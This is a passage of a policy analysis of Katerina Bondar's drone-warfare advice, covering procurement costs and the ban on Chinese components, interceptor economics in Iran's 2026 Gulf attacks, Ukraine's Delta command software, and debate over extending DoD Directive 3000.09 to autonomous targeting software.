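Whether 300,000 drones is a large number depends on how fast an army loses them. At the panel, Valentine used an estimate that Ukraine went through 10,000 small drones a month in some phases of the war, and reckoned that everything the United States had bought would last about a month and a half at that rate. The new program's 300,000 would last two and a half years. But Ukraine contracted nearly 2 million drones in 2024, and at that pace 300,000 would last less than two months. The program therefore makes more sense as a way to build up factories than as a stockpile for a long war.

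Even the final price is more than twice the top of Bondar's $200 to $1,000 range for FPV drones, and over 11 times the bottom. American wages and smaller production runs explain some of the difference. Another reason is that Ukrainian manufacturers can use Chinese parts that American law keeps out of military drones.

### Cheap parts from China

The defense authorization act for fiscal 2020 barred the Pentagon from buying drones with Chinese flight controllers, radios, cameras or gimbals, the mounts that keep a camera steady. The ban did not cover motors or batteries. Batteries were the one part Skydio still bought in China, and it lost that supply when China later sanctioned the company over a sale of drones to Taiwan. By March 2025 Skydio had found a Western replacement, after what Valentine described as a scramble.

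Ukraine has had less choice about using Chinese parts. Fulco reports in *Ukraine Cuts Chinese Drone Dependence, But Critical Gaps Remain* that Ukraine relied almost entirely on Chinese components in 2022 and has since drastically reduced this dependence, but that some essential parts remain hard to replace at the scale and cost it needs. The European Union has waived some of its procurement rules to accommodate this, according to Hood in *Ukraine's Drone War Exposes An Uncomfortable Reliance On China*. Russia is moving closer to Chinese suppliers. Shumlianskyi (2026) writes in *Russia's newest strike drones still depend on Western technology* that Chinese parts are replacing Western ones in the Geran-2, and puts China's share of the drone's foreign electronics at 65 percent by May 2026.

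This limits how far the Pentagon can copy Ukraine. Karber suggested that the United States could buy drones from Ukrainian factories if Ukraine no longer needed them all at the front, but buying any with a Chinese radio or flight controller would break the 2020 law.

Whether drones without Chinese parts are worth their higher price depends on how likely China is to stop deliveries in a war. Suppose a drone costs *c* with Chinese parts and *d* without them, and China stops deliveries with probability *q*. A fixed wartime budget *B* then buys *B*/*d* drones without Chinese parts. With Chinese parts, it buys *B*/*c* if deliveries continue and none if they stop, or (1 − *q*)*B*/*c* on average. Avoiding Chinese parts therefore yields more drones on average if *q* is greater than 1 − *c*/*d*. If *c* is $500 and *d* is the program's $2,300, the threshold is about 78 percent.

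In a war with China, a cutoff of Chinese parts is almost certain, so the expensive drone is the better choice, though it might well not be in a war with another country. The calculation leaves out stockpiles, which would keep a factory running for a while after a cutoff. Valentine recommended storing chips and sensors and, if necessary, using the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct and finance industrial production. Storing parts is safer than storing finished drones, because a manufacturer can still use the parts in a new design when the enemy finds a way to jam the old one.

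### What Chinese suppliers and analysts learn

Bondar sees another problem with Chinese parts. Chinese companies receive orders from both Ukraine and Russia, she said in an interview with Kartlos Sharashenidze of Independence Avenue Media, republished in Ukrainian in *Катерина Бондар* (Фоменко, 2026). When drone makers change a design after a setback at the front, they order different parts, so their suppliers can see which technologies are in growing demand.

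A supplier that received a sudden rush of orders for fiber-optic cable, for instance, would learn that radio links were failing, but less about how well the new drones worked. Russian factories also buy through intermediaries, which may hide the final customer. The information would be useful to China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), only if it reached them from the supplier. Bondar's claim that China could learn from such orders is plausible, but she offers no example of the PLA doing so.

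There is much better evidence that China learns from published accounts of the war. Lee and Bondar (2026), in *Learning Without Bleeding*, trace how quickly Chinese analysts notice new drone tactics and how quickly the PLA applies them. The Russian state translation service ИноСМИ's *Китай штудирует украинский конфликт как учебник. Опыт России очень помог* (2026) carries a detailed account of their method from the South China Morning Post. Lilly Min-Chen Lee, a researcher at a Taiwanese institute, and Bondar examined more than 90 Chinese-language items from 45 publications, dated July 2022 to August 2026. They chose five developments:

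- attacks by sea drones
- FPV drones on fiber-optic cable
- FPV drones that intercept other drones
- raids like Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb, which launched drones from inside Russia against bomber bases
- the organization of drone units

For each tactic, the study looked for the first use in combat, the first Chinese analysis and the first public sign of PLA training or equipment. Chinese analysts usually described a new tactic within four months, but the tactic took a year or more to affect the PLA's training, equipment or organization.

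The delay between Ukraine's operations and China's response varied widely. Four and a half months after Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb of June 1, 2025, a PLA brigade practiced defending against a drone attack with more than 20 drone operators. The Chinese navy held its first known exercise against sea drones in August 2025, nearly three years after a Ukrainian sea drone washed ashore near Sevastopol. China applied lessons about defense to new equipment fastest, since many Chinese authors studied the attacks from the victim's side.

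These dates come from public sources, so the PLA may have reacted earlier in secret. It may also have held some of its exercises for other reasons. Chinese state television did not mention Ukraine in its report on the brigade's drill, and Lee and Bondar inferred the connection.

They also think China will struggle to test its lessons without fighting, and Militarnyi's *CSIS* (2026) adds the PLA's rigid, centralized command to their list of limits. ISW's *Lessons-learned with Chinese Characteristics* (2026) points to a different weakness, that the PLA's long investment in AI-controlled swarms and large reconnaissance drones probably distorts what it sees in Ukraine. Bondar told the 2025 panel that Ukrainian swarms were still experimental and did not work very well, although she argued in a Breaking Defense op-ed that Russia was well on its way to having them.

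### A war across the Pacific

The main objection to Bondar's advice is that the United States is preparing for a possible war with China, which would require different drones. Stacie Pettyjohn, a defense analyst at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, has made this argument.

Distance is the best argument that Ukraine's drone lessons do not carry over to a war with China. An FPV drone flies 5 to 15 kilometers, while the Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometers wide at its narrowest point. American forces on Okinawa would be around 600 kilometers from Taiwan, and those on Guam about 2,700, beyond the range of most one-way attack drones. A drone that can cross such distances needs more fuel, a bigger airframe and better communications. To attack a warship, it also needs a heavier warhead than an FPV drone can carry. Cameras that navigate by landmarks work poorly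 over open water, and software trained on tanks in Ukrainian tree lines will not recognize a landing ship. These requirements raise the price of each drone and make huge numbers harder to afford.

Cheap drones may not give a lasting advantage even on land. The CNAS report on Ukraine found that they had given neither side a decisive edge, partly because both could buy the same commercial technology and copy each other's ideas. China makes much of that technology, so it could probably copy ideas faster than Russia can.

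Short-range drones would still have some use. *Autonomous Battlefield* (Cheung and McReynolds, 2025) describes simulated PLA campaigns against Taiwan in which drones support each phase up to an amphibious landing. Once ashore, Chinese troops would be within range of the defenders' FPV drones. But those drones would need to be on the island already, because a blockade could stop deliveries.

Bondar replied in 2024 that the battlefield shows how an adversary adapts, whatever the region. CNAS's finding about copying gives this some support, because a side whose drones soon lose their advantage has to keep changing them. Curtis Buzzard, who led the US command that supports Ukraine and visited the country more than 30 times in two years, also believes that the lessons extend to the Indo-Pacific (*Are the United States and Its Allies Learning Quickly Enough*, 2026). Neither argument shows that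 China would adapt the way Russia has, since Russia has had years of combat in which to practice.

The objection is strongest against any American plan to stockpile Ukrainian-style FPV drones. It also weakens the case for letting every unit buy its own drones. An average Ukrainian unit could spend roughly $1 million in 2025, which would buy only 14 to 50 one-way attack drones at $20,000 to $70,000 each, so a central office would probably have to buy the long-range drones. Small workshops near the front would be harder to supply on islands under missile attack.

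Short problem statements, flexible contracts, funding for both purchases and redesign, and tests under heavy jamming would be just as useful for a drone that flies 1,000 kilometers. Some of those tests could take place in Ukraine, as they did for Shield AI's V-BAT. Tests there would show whether a long-range drone can survive Russian jamming, but the Pentagon would have to test it over the sea and against ships elsewhere.

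## Cheap drone defense and shared command software: her advice in 2026

In early March 2026, after US and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, Iran fired drones and missiles at Gulf states, several of which host US forces. Long-range drones became an urgent problem for the United States. Bondar analyzed the first week of the attacks in CSIS's *Unpacking Iran’s Drone Campaign in the Gulf*. Her earlier advice had mostly concerned using drones to attack, and she now turned to how the United States should stop them.

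### What Iran launched in a week

Her data cover March 1 to 8 and come from the region's defense ministries and open sources. Drones made up about 71 percent of recorded strikes. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) detected 1,422 drones and 246 missiles, more than half of the total. Iran launched 867 drones and 339 missiles on the first day, then between 190 and 392 weapons a day. Bondar interprets this as an opening wave meant to overwhelm defenses, followed by a pace Iran could sustain.

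The count of "strikes" includes every drone the defenders detected, even those they shot down, so it shows how Iran attacked but not how much damage the drones did. Drones made up about 85 percent of the strikes on the UAE and Saudi Arabia, while missiles made up 68 percent of those on Qatar, where Iran was aiming at Al Udeid Air Base. A cheap defense against drones would therefore have helped the UAE much more than Qatar.

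### The price of stopping a drone

Bondar wants the US military to put a layer of cheap interceptor drones, which destroy other drones in the air, in front of its expensive missiles. Ukraine's interceptors typically cost $2,000 to $4,000, and Ukrainian officials say that more than 60 percent succeed in combat. At a 60 percent success rate, destroying one drone takes an average of 1.7 interceptors, which cost about $3,300 to $6,700. One Patriot missile costs about $4 million, or 600 to 1,200 times as much, and it can also miss. If a Shahed drone costs $20,000 to $70,000, as Samuel Bendett estimated, a defender using interceptor drones spends less than the attacker, while one using Patriots spends at least 57 times as much.

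This leaves out crews, training, the sensors that find the target, and interceptors stationed where the enemy does not attack. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reported deliveries of nearly 950 interceptors a day in December 2025, roughly 29,000 a month. Russia had launched about 5,300 Shahed-type drones in October, so Ukraine was receiving more than five interceptors for each one. Even if Ukraine used all of them, the interceptors would cost only $11,000 to $22,000 per incoming drone.

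The drones that get through are a bigger problem than the price of interceptors. Suppose the Gulf states had sent one interceptor at each of the 867 drones on March 1, then a second and a third at the survivors. If each interceptor had a 60 percent chance of success, about 55 drones would still have reached their targets. The defenders would have used around 1,350 interceptors worth at most $5.4 million, and they would have needed enough warning for three attempts.

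Jet-powered Gerans leave less time for those attempts. A propeller-driven Geran-2 flies at roughly 180 kilometers per hour, and the jet-powered versions fly at more than 300. An interceptor that flies at 300 kilometers per hour and starts 6 kilometers behind a Geran-2 catches it in three minutes. It cannot catch a faster jet from behind, so its crew has to launch it ahead of the target, and a miss may leave no second chance. Faster interceptors would help but would probably cost more. The Gulf states face the same problem. The UAE recovered wreckage of the Shahed-238, Iran's jet-powered model.

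The 60 percent rate from Ukrainian officials does not separate slow targets from fast ones. If the rate against jets were only 20 percent, each kill would cost $10,000 to $20,000, still far less than a Patriot missile. But about half of the jets would get through even with three attempts at each one.

### Seven parts of a drone defense

Bondar considers the interceptors just one of seven components:

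1. Large numbers of cheap interceptor drones
2. Doctrine that assigns them to cheap threats and saves Patriots for cruise and ballistic missiles
3. Trained operators in dedicated counter-drone units
4. Software that combines radar, acoustic and optical sensors into one picture and assigns targets
5. Communications that still work under jamming
6. AI on the interceptor to recognize targets, navigate and coordinate with other interceptors
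7. Constant updates to hardware, software, tactics and training

A friendly-fire incident in Kuwait shows why the fourth part matters. During the attacks, Kuwaiti air defenses mistook three American F-15E fighters for enemy aircraft and shot them down. Hundreds of interceptor drones in the same sky would make such mistakes more likely unless everyone shared reliable information about what was flying there.

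The list is sensible, but Bondar does not rank its parts or estimate their total cost. The sixth part is the least proven, since she had said a year earlier that Ukrainian swarms did not work very well. Buying interceptors is probably the easiest part for the Pentagon to speed up. In November 2026 Defense Secretary Hegseth issued a memo to shorten the approval process for buying and fielding counter-drone weapons (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

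### How soldiers' needs shaped Delta

Bondar made software her main subject in *Defining Autonomy*, a mid-2026 CSIS paper she wrote with Matt Mande, then a research assistant there. They distinguish autonomy on the drone from autonomy in the "orchestration layer", the software that connects many unmanned systems and assigns their tasks. A fully autonomous drone would take a goal, plan its route, navigate without GPS, find the target and choose how to strike it. The orchestration layer tracks whose drone is where, prevents collisions and directs hundreds or thousands of drones at once. Bondar and Mande expect this software to eventually choose targets and weapons as well.

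The practical reason for both is a shortage of people. A single FPV strike now takes three to six people, including a pilot, someone who watches the sensor feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload and a commander who decides to attack. Drones carry out roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides, and Ukraine uses about 400 types.

Ukraine coordinates its drone defenses with Delta, its shared command software. Delta began in 2016 as a digital map that volunteers made to show soldiers in the Donbas what was in front of them. As the war created new needs, developers added tools for keeping drone flights apart, telling friend from foe, streaming live video with AI analysis and sending secure messages. Delta now combines data from drones, commercial satellites, acoustic sensors, allied intelligence and civilians who report sightings through a chatbot. Links to older NATO systems came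 later, when Delta was already working well.

Russian military writers have named Delta as a Ukrainian advantage, and Moscow is urgently building an equivalent called Svod. Russian drone units already use another system, Glaz/Groza, which civilians developed. According to CSIS, Russia has effectively shelved a more ambitious command network that it had pursued for 20 years.

### Maven and the services' separate systems

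The Pentagon's own plan, Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2), is meant to connect every service's sensors and weapons. Bondar and Mande criticize it for starting as a concept at the top and taking years to reach soldiers. In March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg made the Maven Smart System, Palantir's AI software for intelligence and targeting, a program of record and in effect the backbone of CJADC2. Bondar and Mande acknowledge that Maven is in actual use. But it displays intelligence about the enemy, and was not designed to plan missions, keep flights apart and direct thousands of drones in real time.

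The services are also building separate systems. The Navy has Project Overmatch, the Air Force has its Advanced Battle Management System, and the Army is paying teams led by Lockheed Martin and Anduril to prototype a third. Drone makers add their own control software, which works best with their own products. Army Secretary Driscoll told senators that Delta connects "every single drone, every sensor, and every shooting platform", unlike the fragmented American systems. In May 2026 the Army brought major contractors to Fort Carson for a hackathon to make their systems work together, an effort Bondar and Mande call a patch.

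The duplication they describe is real, but they don't compare how quickly Ukrainian and American units find and hit targets, so how much it harms military performance remains unknown. They also acknowledge that Ukraine was able to build Delta almost from scratch. The United States already depends on its ships, aircraft and satellites, and a new system that didn't work with them would be of limited use in the Pacific.

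Their alternative follows five principles:

1. The military owns the orchestration layer, and private industry builds it in response to a simple problem statement.
2. Units use it in training and exercises from the first day.
3. It accepts approved drones, sensors and weapons from any manufacturer.
4. AI is central to it, and the military continually evaluates how the AI performs and where it fails.
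5. Experiments with autonomy begin immediately, in American exercises.

Every service would have to adopt the system, even if it wanted its own. This conflicts somewhat with their praise for Delta, which grew because soldiers found each new tool useful. Training with the software from the start would give American soldiers some influence over it, but Delta's developers had ten years and a war to learn what soldiers needed. A single layer could also become a single point of failure if an enemy hacked or jammed it.

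### Extending Directive 3000.09 to software

The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons is *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, which dates from 2012 and took its current form in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. New systems of this kind generally need senior officials' approval before formal development and again before fielding. A modified system needs new approval if its algorithms, targets, surroundings or the enemy's expected countermeasures differ substantially from those the officials reviewed. The directive prohibits no particular type of weapon, as Lawfare points out.

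Bondar and Mande argue that people still apply the definition of an autonomous weapon to the drone or missile, although the decision to strike may soon come from the software that commands it. If software picks a target and sends a simple drone to hit it, the drone alone may not qualify as autonomous even though no human chose the target. Bondar and Mande would define an autonomous weapon as any agent, in a munition or in command software, that can select and engage targets by itself once activated, which follows the directive's own logic.

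They also say the directive should cover any agent whose actions can lead to killing or destruction. That would include software that only recommends targets to a human, which their formal definition leaves out. The revised directive would need to resolve this difference, which matters a great deal for Maven.

A wider scope could also slow the updates that Bondar wants. If an enemy's new camouflage forces a change in the orchestration layer's algorithms, that change might require another senior review. In Ukraine, such changes can come within a week. The Pentagon could approve a range of changes in advance, but the paper does not discuss this.

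Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, also expects autonomy to move from single weapons into networks, but asks for clearer terms and examples. In one of Tan's scenarios, a commander sends a swarm against a particular tank formation, and the tanks scatter before the swarm arrives. The policy does not make clear whether the swarm may hunt them one by one, or whether the commander would be responsible if the swarm then broke the laws of war.

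### The case for caution

Bondar and Mande want experiments to begin now because, they write, Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems and learning from every engagement. Earlier in the same paper, they say that nobody has fielded true autonomy from start to finish, and that Russia has come closest with its V2U drone. The earlier claim is more careful, and if it is right, the Pentagon still has a reason to hurry but has more time to test.

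In July 2026 a Russian drone with experimental AI killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia, according to Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*. Its operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks at a gas station. Flying without a link to its operators, it failed to clear a building and exploded near people who were sheltering. Soldiers can also fool recognition software with something as simple as tires on a tank. A shared orchestration layer could make such errors worse, because one false identification might send several services' drones to the wrong place.

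Human approval may not catch the error. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that early in the 2026 Iran war, American forces mistakenly struck a girls' school labeled as a military facility in reportedly outdated data. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that the strike killed about 120 children and that Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Press reports citing US officials attribute the school strike to old intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November, and Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

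A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. Many people share that work, so the average doesn't measure how long anyone spent checking the school. But officers under time pressure may approve a long list of software-suggested targets with little scrutiny. A Pentagon official told NOTUS that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions, but the directive's standard is "appropriate levels of human judgment", which Tan notes has no agreed definition.

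Legal responsibility is even harder to determine. Some lawyers say commanders remain liable under existing law for any weapon they deploy. Castellanos-Jankiewicz replies that international criminal law requires intent tied to a specific attack, and the operators in Zaporizhzhia had chosen only a category of target. Prosecutors would struggle to prove that anyone meant to kill those three people. Castellanos-Jankiewicz therefore wants a treaty that obligates governments and makes the weapons' manufacturers liable.

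Human judgment also fails. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) argues for keeping human judgment and begins with a Ranger platoon's firefight in Afghanistan in 2009. A fair test would compare the mistakes soldiers make with and without AI in similar conditions.

Bondar and Mande's fourth principle could supply that comparison, because it calls for testing before deployment and analysis after each mission. It is their best answer to unreliable recognition. Its weakness is that American exercises rarely include an enemy who changes camouflage every week. The Pentagon would also have to do the evaluations properly, and its AI projects do not always closely follow its existing guidelines, according to an October 2026 congressional watchdog report described in Eisner (2026), *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*.

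Government ownership would keep a company's executives from deciding how the military may use the software, and it could give investigators easier access to strike records. But it would not give an officer more time to check a target, and it would not settle who is guilty when the software selects the wrong one. The five principles set no minimum for human review, which is a serious gap in a plan where software is expected to take over the whole sequence from detection to attack.

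The call for experiments is easier to accept because Bondar and Mande want them run in exercises that the United States controls. Such trials can reveal many errors without putting civilians at risk, but they would not by themselves justify using the same software in combat.

### Where policy stood in December 2026

President Trump's memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered the Pentagon to revise Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year. Freedberg (2026), in *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*, describes this as part of a sweeping revision of Biden-era guardrails on military AI. The deadline passed in early September, and by early December there was no public sign of a new version, so it is unknown whether the Pentagon will extend the directive to command software.

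The Senate's defense authorization bill would bar the military from using AI to plan attacks without appropriate human judgment, but does not define that term. Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official who was responsible for updating the directive under President Biden, told NOTUS that Congress could make a difference by putting the human role into law.

Bondar and Mande wanted the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), the successor to the Replicator program, to build the orchestration layer. DAWG began in late 2025 with $225 million, and the Pentagon requested roughly $54 billion for it for fiscal 2027, about 240 times as much. That request probably largely overlaps with the $53.6 billion drone initiative in the same year's budget request.

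Much of the Pentagon's drone money seems to have depended on reconciliation. In June the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said the department would have to give up some traditional weapons to buy drones if reconciliation failed (Freedberg, 2026, *Pentagon may ‘sacrifice’ traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails*). By late November Senator Chris Coons, the top Democrat on the Senate's defense spending subcommittee, was saying that Congress had run out of time for it (Beinart, 2026, *Coons*). The regular 2027 budget was also unsettled.

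Some of the money may still come through that budget. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends about $92 billion above the discretionary request for priorities that include drones and drone defense. The committee argues that progress depends on steady increases, not just one-time funding. DAWG's share was still undecided.

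Bondar and Mande had hoped that DAWG would become the core of a sub-unified command beneath an existing headquarters. Hegseth's planned Autonomous Warfare Command would instead be the military's 12th full combatant command, according to Peniston (2026) in *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*. Each service will set up a component command for it, according to Myers and Tucker (2026) in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*.

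A November 30 memo gives the Pentagon until December 31 to discuss the command's legal powers with Congress and until January 7, 2027, to send Trump a nominee for commander, according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. If Congress passes no law before the planned start in October, the memo says Hegseth can delegate powers he already has.

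Vincent's account does not mention DAWG, so its place in the new structure is unclear. The memo's mission statement promises cheap unmanned systems and "winning the cost exchange", which fits Bondar's advice on interceptors. The statement does not mention shared command software, so the Pentagon has yet to say who will build that orchestration layer.
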